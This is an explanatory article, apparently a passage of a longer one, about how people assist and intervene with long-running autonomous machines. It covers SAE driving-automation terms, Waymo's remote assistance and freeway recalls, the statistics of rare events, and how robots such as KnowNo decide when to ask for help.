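# Human Assistance and Operator Intervention in Long-Duration Autonomous Systems

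## The systems and the kinds of human help they receive

A long-duration autonomous system is a machine that does physical work for weeks, months or years without a person steering each movement. Examples include robotaxis, hospital delivery robots, ocean gliders and planetary rovers. People plan their work, look at the data they send back, answer their requests for help and, when the machines are within reach, sometimes move them by hand. Research on this help comes from robotics, safety engineering and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Legislators have also taken an interest since robotaxis began carrying paying passengers.

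Autonomous systems need human help when they meet conditions their designers did not assume. In *Challenges in Achieving Long-term Autonomy*, Hai Lin, an electrical engineer at the University of Notre Dame, describes the setting as an "open" real world that is uncertain and changing. He calls an operation long-term when it lasts much longer than the assumptions made beforehand stay valid. By this definition, whether an operation is long-term depends on more than its duration. A robot in a fenced factory area might run for a year while its designers' assumptions still hold, but roadworks can make a car's map out of date in one morning. Designers can reduce the problem by planning for more cases in advance, but they cannot eliminate it.

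### Four machines and who can reach them

A robotaxi ride lasts minutes, but the service runs day and night. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the Alphabet-owned company's fleet drives over four million miles and provides over 400,000 rides a week. People can easily reach the cars, either remotely or in person. A remote worker can view a car's cameras over the mobile network within a fraction of a second, a technician can drive out to it, and a police officer can walk up and knock on the window.

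A hospital service robot carries linen, meals or medicines along corridors and in lifts, often in the same building for years, with breaks to recharge. Nurses, porters and visitors pass it all day, so the nearest helper is usually a few steps away, though that person has other work to do and probably no training. A remote support desk may be able to restart the software, but it cannot move a trolley blocking the lift.

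An ocean glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn part of that vertical motion into forward travel. This takes so little power that a glider can stay at sea for months. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so operators can communicate with the glider only when it surfaces and connects to a satellite. Retrieving it takes a boat and perhaps several days. An uncrewed ship can keep its satellite link for most of a voyage, but like the glider, it has nobody aboard to fix physical problems, such as a rope caught in the propeller.

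The Perseverance Mars rover is the extreme case, because nobody can touch it and every message takes minutes to arrive. NASA reported that it completed a marathon distance, 42.195 km, in June 2026, after five years and four months on the planet, and that it covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes on its record day. Its average is about 22 metres per Martian day. IFLScience's *Perseverance Just Completed A Marathon On Mars* quotes Mark Maimone as saying that the rover now does over 90% of its driving autonomously. NASA explains that engineers still plan each day's activities, but once a drive begins the rover is on its own, using software that checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead. This is because of the signal delay. If Mars is five light-minutes away, a question and its answer take at least ten minutes. At the pace of the record drive, the rover covers about 16 metres in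 that time, which is roughly as far ahead as its software can check.

Waiting for help also disrupts others more in some settings than in others. A rover can sit on a slope overnight without getting in anyone's way. A stopped robotaxi gets an answer far sooner, but it may be waiting in a live traffic lane or in front of a fire station.

Thomas Sheridan of MIT, whose 1992 book on telerobotics is a standard reference, called this division of labour supervisory control. A person intermittently instructs a computer and receives information from it, while the computer runs the fast loop of sensing and acting. A slow link does less harm under this arrangement than under direct steering because the onboard computer handles the time-critical reactions.

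### Who controls the motion

The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists definitions for remote support among the main changes in that year's revision, which SAE made jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

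The central notion is the dynamic driving task: all the real-time work of driving, including steering, braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there and planning manoeuvres. It leaves out strategic choices such as where to go and when. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform this entire task on a sustained basis. At Level 3 the ADS still counts on a person who will take over when it issues an alert. At Level 4, where robotaxis belong, it must cope with its own failures and limits without that person, though only under stated conditions. (Critics object that the level says little about how often people actually step in.)

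Those stated conditions are the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed the system, such as places, weather, times of day and kinds of road. One of its examples is a driverless truck carrying parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on prescribed roads and only in daylight. The edge of an ODD is not always sharp. In another example, a motorway feature that requires visible lane lines drives through a short stretch of faded ones by relying on its map and the vehicle ahead, and calls for the human only when the lines disappear for longer. The ADS determines when a passing change is serious enough to require a fallback, which is the response to a failure or to leaving the ODD.

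When a Level 4 system's fallback succeeds, the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to its depot, depending on what has failed and where. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this condition from the minimal risk manoeuvre that leads to it. It warns that either may still carry more risk than people would accept, so a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state. Other sectors need a looser definition of a stable state. An underwater glider in trouble, for example, may surface and drift while transmitting its position.

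People can help in four ways, and in each it matters who controls the motion.

| Kind of help | What the person contributes | Who controls the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Attention to the machine's data | The machine |
| Remote assistance | Information, permission or a suggested path | The machine |
| Remote driving | Steering, braking and acceleration from elsewhere | The remote person |
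| On-site intervention | Clearing an obstacle, giving directions, driving or towing | The machine, until someone takes the controls or tows it away |

Monitoring means watching in order to notice trouble, not just being available to respond. SAE International gives the example of a person who hears a telephone ring but was not necessarily monitoring it. By that standard, a worker who waits for requests is not monitoring a fleet. Waymo says its assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle or set of vehicles.

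J3016 defines remote assistance as the event-driven provision of "information or advice" by a remotely located human to help a driverless vehicle continue its trip when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The ADS performs the whole driving task during remote assistance. In remote driving, a person performs part or all of that task in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS. A remote driver can be close to the vehicle or even inside it, such as someone in the back seat who moves the car with a key fob. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver under J3016, because the officer has only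 changed the conditions that the ADS senses.

The two definitions don't clearly cover some cases, such as when the assistant draws a path and the car follows it exactly. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on which of three stages of the driving software receives the person's input. *Sense* builds a picture of the surroundings, *Plan* chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed, and *Act* sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The person is giving remote assistance if the vehicle processes their input only at Sense or Plan, and is driving remotely if the input goes straight to Act. By this test, a drawn path counts as assistance, provided the vehicle's own software still checks it and carries it out.

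Under this test, the operator's equipment does not determine which kind of help they are giving. Shi and colleagues imagine an operator with a steering wheel who steers around a shape on the screen. If the car uses this input only as confirmation that the obstacle is real and plans its own path around it, the operator has assisted. They also include monitoring within the other two forms of remote operation rather than treating it as a separate one, since watching has to serve some purpose. A 2025 proposal by Wolf and others, which Shi and colleagues discuss, adds "remote intervention" as a category for brief overriding commands such as ordering a safe stop or sounding the horn.

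However, an assistant may share responsibility for safety even when the car controls its own motion. If the assistant reports that an area is drivable, the car may disregard an object it had detected there. The car still steers itself, but its collision avoidance may no longer protect whatever is in that spot. Shi and colleagues therefore hold that the assistant must keep watching whenever the advice takes a vehicle outside its ODD.

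Companies rely heavily on the distinction between assistance and driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its specialists can only inform or advise and have no means of driving a truck remotely. In its own letter to the senator, Waymo said it had never used remote driving, and then described a tool for a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it was out of the lane. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training. Under the test above, whether such a prompt would be assistance or driving depends on which stage of the software receives it, and Waymo's description does not make that clear.

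### A blocked lane, from start to finish

A robotaxi may reach roadworks where oddly placed cones make it unclear which lane is closed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses a similar case to explain the company's service, and the stages of help are much the same for other machines.

The process begins when the ADS detects that its reading of the scene is ambiguous and sends a help request. J3016 describes a situation the system cannot manage, but the threshold for asking can be lower. Waymo told Markey that its cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, so a request does not by itself mean that a car is stuck.

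Next, the car makes a *safe stop*, or at least waits cautiously. It slows or halts and keeps sensing, since the truck that hides the second row of cones may drive away. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, though it gave the senator no figures. A pause of a few seconds is not yet a minimal risk condition, because the trip can still continue, but it may become one if no answer comes. Aurora says that if a truck's request went unanswered, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

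Meanwhile, Waymo routes the request to an agent certified for that type of question, which requires enough *staffing* for one to be free. The agent then gives the *remote answer*. According to Waymo, agents can view the live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the feeds to see how the scene developed. The agent may only name the closed lane, or may tell the car which lane to use. In the hardest cases, the agent proposes a path. Transmission takes a median of about 150 milliseconds one way from American centres and 250 from those abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds on average, so most of the delay comes from the person looking and thinking.

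The car then checks the answer and moves on. In one case Waymo described to Markey, the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

If no answer works, the next step is *recovery on the spot*. Waymo sends its roadside crew to retrieve the car manually. A *record* remains afterwards. Waymo says it logs every interaction between agent and vehicle, and engineers and investigators can use such logs.

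Losing the connection is most dangerous when the car is halfway through the roadworks. Brettin and colleagues divide a similar episode into four steps (the car arrives, calls, drives through with help, and continues alone) and consider what happens if the link degrades during the third. In their example the roadworks are outside the car's ODD. The ADS then cannot carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre because it was not designed for the place, and the operator cannot do so over a failing link. J3016 also has a roadworks example, but there the unannounced construction is within the ODD, so a Level 4 car should still be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The same roadworks can therefore be a nuisance or a serious hazard, depending on whether the designers included them in the ODD.

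### An illustrative fleet

To show what rates of rare events mean in practice, the worked examples apply them to a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each running 15 hours a day, or 3,000 × 15 = 45,000 vehicle-hours a day. Only the fleet size comes from a real company, Waymo, which had 3,000 vehicles as of 17 February 2026. Its fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000, according to an October 2026 Semafor report that Rob Stumpf cites in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

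The 15 hours are an assumption, but a plausible one. Four million miles a week across 3,000 cars is about 190 miles per car per day. Over 15 hours, that averages nearly 13 mph, a believable pace for city traffic with stops and waiting. Any other rate applied to this fleet is also an assumption unless a named source supplies it.

A fleet this large often encounters situations that are rare for any one car. If a certain strange situation occurs once in 45,000 hours of operation, a single car running 15 hours a day would go more than eight years between encounters, while the fleet would have about one a day.

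## Why behaviour cannot be fully specified before deployment

Before deploying a machine, developers must decide how it should behave in the situations it will meet. They write rules, train its software on examples, or usually do both, but they can only draw on what they know at the time. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that developers will always fail to anticipate some situations, and gives five reasons.

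### Five reasons for surprises

People keep inventing things, so a machine may encounter an object that did not exist when its developers finished their work, and its owner may never install the update that covers it. A pavement delivery robot designed before rental electric scooters became common would have had no category for a scooter lying across its path.

Developers also leave out unlikely cases on purpose, to save time and money. Marron and colleagues note that developers sometimes count on people nearby to handle these cases. The designers of a hospital robot may know that a linen trolley can block a lift but write no procedure for it, because their plan relies on a porter to move the trolley.

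A successful product also spreads to places its developers do not know. In one of the paper's examples, a car trained to drive on the right ends up in a country where people drive on the left. Developers can look for such cases by imagining a harder setting than the one they intend. For a car meant for a quiet modern suburb, Marron and colleagues suggest a narrow alley in a medieval town packed with tourists.

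Combinations of conditions are harder to search because their number grows exponentially. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness or a failed traffic light, give just over a million combinations (2²⁰). Testing each combination for one minute would take two years. With thirty conditions, it would take about 2,000 years. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 produced such a combination. Waymo's cars handled a dark traffic light by asking a remote worker to confirm how to proceed. According to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026), so many cars asked at once that Waymo's staff could not keep up, and several cars stalled in traffic.

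Finally, some people attack machines, and they look for weaknesses that developers did not prepare for. Someone who notices that driverless cars stop for traffic cones could strand one by putting a cone on its bonnet. Attackers can also change their method once developers fix a weakness, so past data is a poor guide to what they will do next.

Marron and colleagues define "unexpected" relative to a particular system. An object, event or state is unexpected if the system has no representation of that kind of thing, or has one but cannot match what it senses to it at the time. The second condition can make ordinary things unexpected. If a car's software has a category for roadworks but fails to recognise a particular row of cones, the roadworks are unexpected for that car, though no human driver would find them strange.

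### Autonomics, and cases that people did foresee

An earlier paper, *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019), called more broadly for a shared engineering foundation for autonomous systems. It would cover how to specify behaviour, how to simulate and test it in rich environments, and how to combine hand-written models with machine learning.

Even one simple goal is hard to specify. The specification for a robot that replaces a cleaner could list actions (where and how to sweep), things to remove (dust, hair) or results (what the floor should look like afterwards). None of these covers whether the robot may unplug a lamp that is in the way. Some requirements become apparent only once the machine is running. For example, a vehicle that repeats its route very precisely may wear a track in the grass, which nobody had thought to prohibit.

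Harel and colleagues listed flooding, poorly marked temporary diversions, and spoken or signalled police instructions among the hard problems for driverless cars. In 2026, at least seven years later, Waymo issued recalls over flooded roads, freeway roadworks and police hand signals. Predicting these situations was not enough, because developers must also describe a situation well enough for software to recognise each instance, and decide what the machine should do. Harel and colleagues point out that engineers cannot yet describe many of the conditions they can imagine, and that even where they can, the right instructions may still be unclear.

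The flood recall is a case of unclear instructions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's account of the recall, published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed, and the water swept it into a creek. This flood was not "unexpected" under the definition above, since the software had a category for flood water and applied it correctly, but the response was wrong. SFist suggests that Waymo had overcorrected after earlier versions stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles. Whether or not that is the explanation, the designers had to choose how likely deep water must be before a car stops, weighing the risk of blocking traffic against the risk of driving into a flood.

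### What duration adds

The longer a machine runs, the more of its designers' assumptions go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) surveys robots in space, at sea, in the air, on farms, on roads and in buildings, and sorts the changes responsible by how fast they occur.

Short-term change happens in front of the robot, such as when a person walks past. Medium-term change happens between visits, when someone moves the furniture or different cars occupy the parking spaces. The robot then has to decide whether to correct its map, and Kunze and colleagues warn that deleting the old version is risky because the change may be temporary. Long-term change includes the seasons, plant growth and the wear of surfaces.

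Some changes in a robot's environment are regular enough to predict. For example, some researchers in the survey used Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into regular cycles, to model a building's daily and weekly rhythms and forecast its state. The difficulty is with changes that follow no pattern the robot has had time to observe.

A robot's task can change as well as its environment. A hospital that bought a robot to carry linen may later want it to carry blood samples, which must not sit in a corridor for an hour. The robot also ages, and a scratched lens or worn wheel can invalidate measurements that were correct on the first day. The robot itself causes some of the changes in its environment, as the worn grass shows.

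Kunze and colleagues left most factory and warehouse robots out of their survey. Those robots last for years, largely because their owners control the surroundings. Two research projects had attempted continuous autonomous operation in ordinary buildings, and their longest uninterrupted runs were 28 and 13 days.

Those figures are old, but more recent work describes similar difficulties in homes. *Environment Modeling for Service Robots From a Task Execution Perspective* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists poor long-term autonomy among the problems that have limited the deployment of service robots. *Learning to Live* (2026) describes a home robot that ran for one continuous day, and leaves its reliability over longer periods as an open question. Replaying the day's recording made it possible to compare different versions of the software, but a replay cannot show how a different action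 would have changed what the robot saw later, so it would miss effects like the worn grass.

*A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes other tests that send a robot through the same place repeatedly to check whether its model drops passing objects and keeps permanent structures. These are good tests of medium-term change, but a few passes cannot reproduce years of wear.

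### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a situation arises on average once per million vehicle-hours. The illustrative fleet of 3,000 cars, at 45,000 vehicle-hours a day, would meet it about every 22 days (1,000,000 ÷ 45,000). With the 20,000 cars Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, the interval would be just over three days. If there were a thousand types of situation, each this rare, the 3,000 cars would meet about 45 such situations a day.

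These figures assume that all cars in the fleet meet the situation at the same average rate, and that the rate stays constant. But hazards often cluster, since one storm or badly marked road closure can affect many cars on the same afternoon.

Showing that a dangerous event happens less than once per million hours takes about three times as long as the average wait for an event at that rate. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). At a rate of one per million hours, this probability falls to 5% when T/1,000,000 = ln 20 ≈ 3, or after about 3 million hours. If a fleet completes 3 million hours without the event, its operators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because zero events in n hours gives an upper limit of about 3/n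 on the hourly rate.

The illustrative fleet would need 3,000,000 ÷ 45,000 ≈ 67 days. If the event happened once during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours, or 105 days. Even a fleet whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance, e^(−1.5), of completing 3 million hours without an event.

The 67-day calculation assumes that the cars, their software and the world stay the same throughout, and that someone notices every event. A clean record from a dry summer is weak evidence of how the cars will handle winter floods. Software also changes. On 20 April 2026, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, and on 16 June, 57 days later, it began to install a safety update. Strictly, the count starts again after each change, unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the event in question. This is one reason to agree with Harel and colleagues that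 miles driven are an insufficient measure of testing.

The rule of three also requires testers to name the event in advance. To estimate how often the fleet will meet something new, they can use the Good–Turing method. Suppose a log of 10,000 help requests includes 400 that are the only one of their type. A request picked at random from the log then has a 4% chance of being of a type that doesn't appear among the other 9,999. If future requests follow the same pattern as the logged ones, the next request therefore has about a 4% chance of being of a new type.

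This estimate depends on how finely people sort the log. If they record every kind of fallen branch separately, they will find more types that appear only once. The estimate also depends on future requests coming from the same mixture of situations as past ones, so 4% would probably be too low after a move to a new city. The log includes only requests for help, so a car that drives into a closed lane without recognising the closure is not counted. However, a new type of request is not necessarily dangerous, because an existing response may work well.

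### Restricting where the machine works

Engineers cannot list every situation a machine might meet in the open world, but they can try to restrict its operational design domain (ODD) to conditions they understand. This works in warehouses, and Waymo often responds to newly discovered problems this way. According to NHTSA, on the day of the April flood the company used weather controls and map changes to exclude more times and places in which a high-speed road might flood.

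However, conditions can change around a machine that started its trip well inside the ODD. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, recounts that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before heavy rain reached San Francisco in November. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. The effectiveness of a weather-based restriction is limited by the accuracy of the forecast and the operator's knowledge of which streets flood.

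A machine can also cross the boundary without detecting it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

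Excluding roadworks from the ODD would not have stopped the cars that failed to recognise them. A car has to detect roadworks to determine that it is leaving its ODD, so the same perception failure causes both the driving error and the failure of the safeguard. Operators can help by entering planned closures on the map, and the works in Phoenix had been planned in advance. But this does not help with a closure that a crew sets up in the wrong place or a police officer improvises.

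Waymo then updated its software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when a car might be in one, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight further incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Assuming all 4,488 cars in the fleet ran 15 hours a day over those 40 days, eleven incidents amount to about four per million vehicle-hours. The rate per hour of freeway driving must have been higher, since the cars also drive on city streets.

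California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in every other market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This kind of restriction is effective because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, but it also removes a large part of the service passengers were paying for.

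Some conditions are too widespread to exclude at all. The other recall that Rivers describes concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. An officer may direct traffic on any street, so no map or weather rule can keep a car away from hand signals. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of expert workshops, describe the general problem. They observe that autonomous systems work in environments without clear boundaries, which may change abruptly, and conclude that evidence of safety holds only for its intended context. (This has consequences for how authorities approve such systems.)

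### Relying on learned models to generalise

Another reply is that engineers no longer need to list situations. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still steers around it, and software that has learned from enough varied data might do the same. Much of this hope rests on foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

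Robotaxis already handle widely varied situations. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites company data covering 170 million fully autonomous miles, according to which Waymo is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. At the 13 mph assumed for the illustrative fleet, that is about 13 million hours of driving, during which the cars must have met many scenes that no engineer had described. However, the data come from the company and count only crashes. They would not include any of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn, because none ended in a collision. A car can fail to understand a situation many times before the failure appears in crash statistics.

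Researchers are cautious about how well autonomous systems generalise beyond their training data. *2COOOL* (2025), which introduces a workshop on road hazards missing from labelled training data, says that most autonomous vehicles still operate under a closed-world assumption, meaning that their developers expect conditions on the road to resemble the training data. It presents foundation models as a promising direction, but that is not evidence that they have solved the problem.

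*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) points out that deployed systems meet several kinds of novelty, which need different handling. It proposes a test based on photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, with new species, new behaviours, new combinations of each, and new lighting or weather. The software receives no signal when the novelty begins. The paper concludes that effective and efficient learning during operation remains a significant open problem. Although the test does not involve driving, a robotaxi also has to adapt without being told that its surroundings have changed.

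Robots that handle objects currently have a limited ability to generalise. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), from the robot maker Astribot, reports that foundation models have begun to manage simple tasks without specific training, such as opening drawers or picking up common objects. For harder tasks, the company trains the model further on expert demonstrations, which makes it reliable in the situations they cover. But experts rarely fumble, so the demonstrations contain few examples of recovery from a failed grasp. After a small error, the robot is in a state it has seldom encountered, where it is more likely to make another. Astribot therefore lets the robot practise, has people correct it when necessary, and trains it on the results, so generalisation improves partly through human intervention.

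The freeway incidents suggest a similar limit. Waymo knew about the failures in April and May and changed the software to address them, but the update did not generalise to all the closures that followed, and its cars entered other closed lanes in the autumn. The update may still have prevented many incidents, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly.

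Harel and colleagues argue that many of the challenges they identify would remain even if researchers resolved all the open issues in machine learning. For example, a car that could measure the depth of every puddle would still need someone to decide how much risk of getting stuck is acceptable to avoid blocking the road.

### Surprises and the need for people

There is strong evidence that some surprises will remain, but this does not establish that machines will always need human help. A machine needs help only if it cannot deal with a surprise acceptably by itself and a person can do better in the time available.

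Marron and colleagues reject the first of these conditions as a general rule. They reproduce a 2011 image from Japan of motorists turning round and driving away after seeing a tsunami. Few of those drivers can have had a plan for that situation, but getting away from danger was enough. The paper proposes giving machines similar general rules, such as slowing down when they cannot understand what is happening. A delivery robot could gently push an unknown object to find out whether it is an empty box, and a car could leave a lane when other drivers are all leaving it. A machine could also ask for help, possibly from another machine.

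Kunze and colleagues come closer to the stronger claim. They write that long-running systems "will certainly require additional information" in unforeseen situations, and they expect users, maintenance staff or experts to provide it. That was a reasonable judgement about the robots of 2018, and it still fits current practice. Waymo's response to the spring incidents, for example, included more remote assistance for cars that enter a freeway construction zone. But this evidence does not show whether machines will still need such help in twenty years.

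People also help machines with problems that designers expected. A flat tyre is predictable, for example, but a robotaxi cannot change its own wheel. Better perception would not remove the need for this kind of help, although a repair robot might.

The number of requests that arrive each day matters more immediately to an operator. If better software cuts requests per car to a tenth while the fleet grows tenfold, staff will receive as many requests as before, and a larger share may be of kinds they have never seen.

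## How a machine decides to ask for help

The number of requests an operator receives depends partly on how each machine decides to send one. A machine that asks too often wastes its helpers' time and delays its own work, while one that asks too rarely makes mistakes a person could have prevented. Designers have to choose what triggers a request and how sure the machine must be before it acts alone.

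### What triggers a request

The most obvious trigger is a failure, such as a sensor that stops sending data or planning software that finds no path to the goal. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) treats these failures as events that switch a robot from "confident" to "not confident". The robot can also track a quantity, such as its battery level or the spread of its estimates of its own position, and ask for help when the value crosses a threshold that designers set by experiment.

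A stall is harder to detect, because each step may succeed. A hospital robot that backs away from a trolley, plans a new route and drives up to the same trolley again is working normally at every moment. Marron and colleagues compare this to a fly that keeps trying to escape through a window pane, and propose that machines use their history to notice when they return to an earlier state. They also mention an MIT robot that fell at a 2015 robotics competition while stepping out of a vehicle that was still moving. If its software had checked for the forward motion, or for the shaking before the fall, the robot might have stayed upright.

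Low confidence can trigger a request before anything has gone wrong. Recognition software typically gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the machine asks for help when the best score is too low. This works well only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time, but neural networks often give scores that are too high.

Software can also check whether an input is unfamiliar by measuring how far it lies from the training examples. This helps because a network may give a high confidence score to an image unlike anything it has seen. But an unfamiliar input, such as a bus in an unusual colour, may still be easy to classify, and a familiar scene can be ambiguous.

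Finally, designers can write a fixed rule that requires the machine to ask for confirmation however confident it is. Waymo's cars did this at dark traffic lights, and a similar rule could make a car ask whether a school bus has its warning signals on. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only situations that the designers listed and the machine can recognise.

### When a request is worth its cost

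A request takes up a person's time and usually delays the machine, so it should bring a large enough reduction in risk to justify this. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's preferred action is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong action, *c* the cost of asking, and *h* the probability that the helper's answer is wrong. If the machine acts alone, its expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, it pays *c* and still faces an expected loss of *hL* from wrong answers. It should therefore ask when

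*pL* > *c* + *hL*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L* + *h*.

Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 100, a request causes a loss of 2, and helpers are wrong 1% of the time. Asking then loses 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3 on average, so the machine should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 3%. If that chance is 5%, acting alone loses 5 on average, 2 more than asking. If it is 1%, acting alone loses only 1, so asking would also lose 2 more than necessary.

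The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong action causes a loss of 10,000, the threshold drops to 1.02%, and if the loss is only 10, the threshold is 21%. The threshold can never fall below the helper's own error rate, because asking doesn't help when the machine is less likely to be wrong than its helper.

Some of the earlier research that Sidaoui and colleagues review uses the same reasoning and calls it "value of information". Here the value of the answer is the loss it is expected to prevent, (*p* − *h*)*L*, and the machine asks for help when this value exceeds the cost of asking.

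In practice, *h* is hard to estimate. A helper who is wrong 1% of the time overall may be wrong much more often in the situations that confuse the machine, since fog or a badly placed cone can confuse people too. The costs also depend on whom the machine asks. Marron and colleagues point out that designers must decide whether the machine should contact a person or another machine, whether the helper should be nearby or in a control centre, and what skills and information the helper needs.

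Delay raises the cost of asking. If each second of waiting costs 0.1 in the example above, the threshold changes as follows.

| Wait for an answer | Total cost of the request | Ask if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 4% |
| 1 minute | 8 | 9% |
| 10 minutes | 62 | 63% |

The threshold depends on how much is lost during a delay rather than on how long the delay lasts. A parked Mars rover might lose only 0.001 per second, so a ten-minute wait would raise the threshold to 3.6%. A robotaxi in a live traffic lane could lose more in a few seconds than the rover does in ten minutes. A long wait can also make the answer worse, because the scene may change before it arrives.

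A machine can spend less time waiting for help if it asks early and keeps working on the problem. This helps explain why Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and why they resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. The car loses little time, but a request may still take some of a human agent's attention.

Designers also need a plan for when nobody answers. Sidaoui and colleagues suggest that the robot can keep waiting, ask again, put the task on hold and do another one, or treat the silence as approval or refusal after a set time. Treating silence as approval might be reasonable for a robot sorting parcels, but it would be dangerous for a car that has asked whether a possibly flooded road is safe to drive on.

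### Mistakes the machine does not notice

The rule above uses the machine's own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose the machine estimates a 2% chance of error when the true figure is 10%. It acts alone, because 2% is below the threshold, and its expected loss is 10 instead of the 3 it would have lost by asking.

Lowering the threshold helps when the machine is at least somewhat uncertain, but does little when it has missed the problem altogether. The Waymo cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix had not recognised the closures, so they may have had no more reason to ask for help than on any open ramp. A threshold low enough to trigger a request there would also have triggered requests on ordinary ramps throughout the day.

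Sidaoui and colleagues argue that if a robot gets help only when it requests it, any failure to detect that it needs help can have serious consequences. For example, its laser scanner might miss a transparent obstacle. Their system therefore also lets a supervisor step in unasked. In an experiment on automated jigsaw puzzles, this system did better than both full autonomy and help on request alone. They call the evidence preliminary. A supervisor who can see the whole puzzle also has a much easier job than someone responsible for many cars.

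### Prediction sets and KnowNo

Because confidence scores are unreliable, some researchers adjust them using examples with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robots That Ask For Help*, using a method called conformal prediction. Their system, KnowNo, is for robots that plan their actions with a large language model (a foundation model trained on text).

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The robot's language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

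Before using the robot, developers collect a calibration set of similar scenarios and mark the correct option in each. KnowNo's calibration sets had 400 scenarios each. For every scenario, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. To include the correct option at least 85% of the time, the software ranks the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 341st (401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up) as the threshold, *q*. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. These options form the *prediction set*.

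If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose. When *q* is 0.8, for example, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 20%. If the model gives 60% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks. If the model gives 90% to the plastic bowl, no other option can reach 20%, so the robot proceeds without asking.

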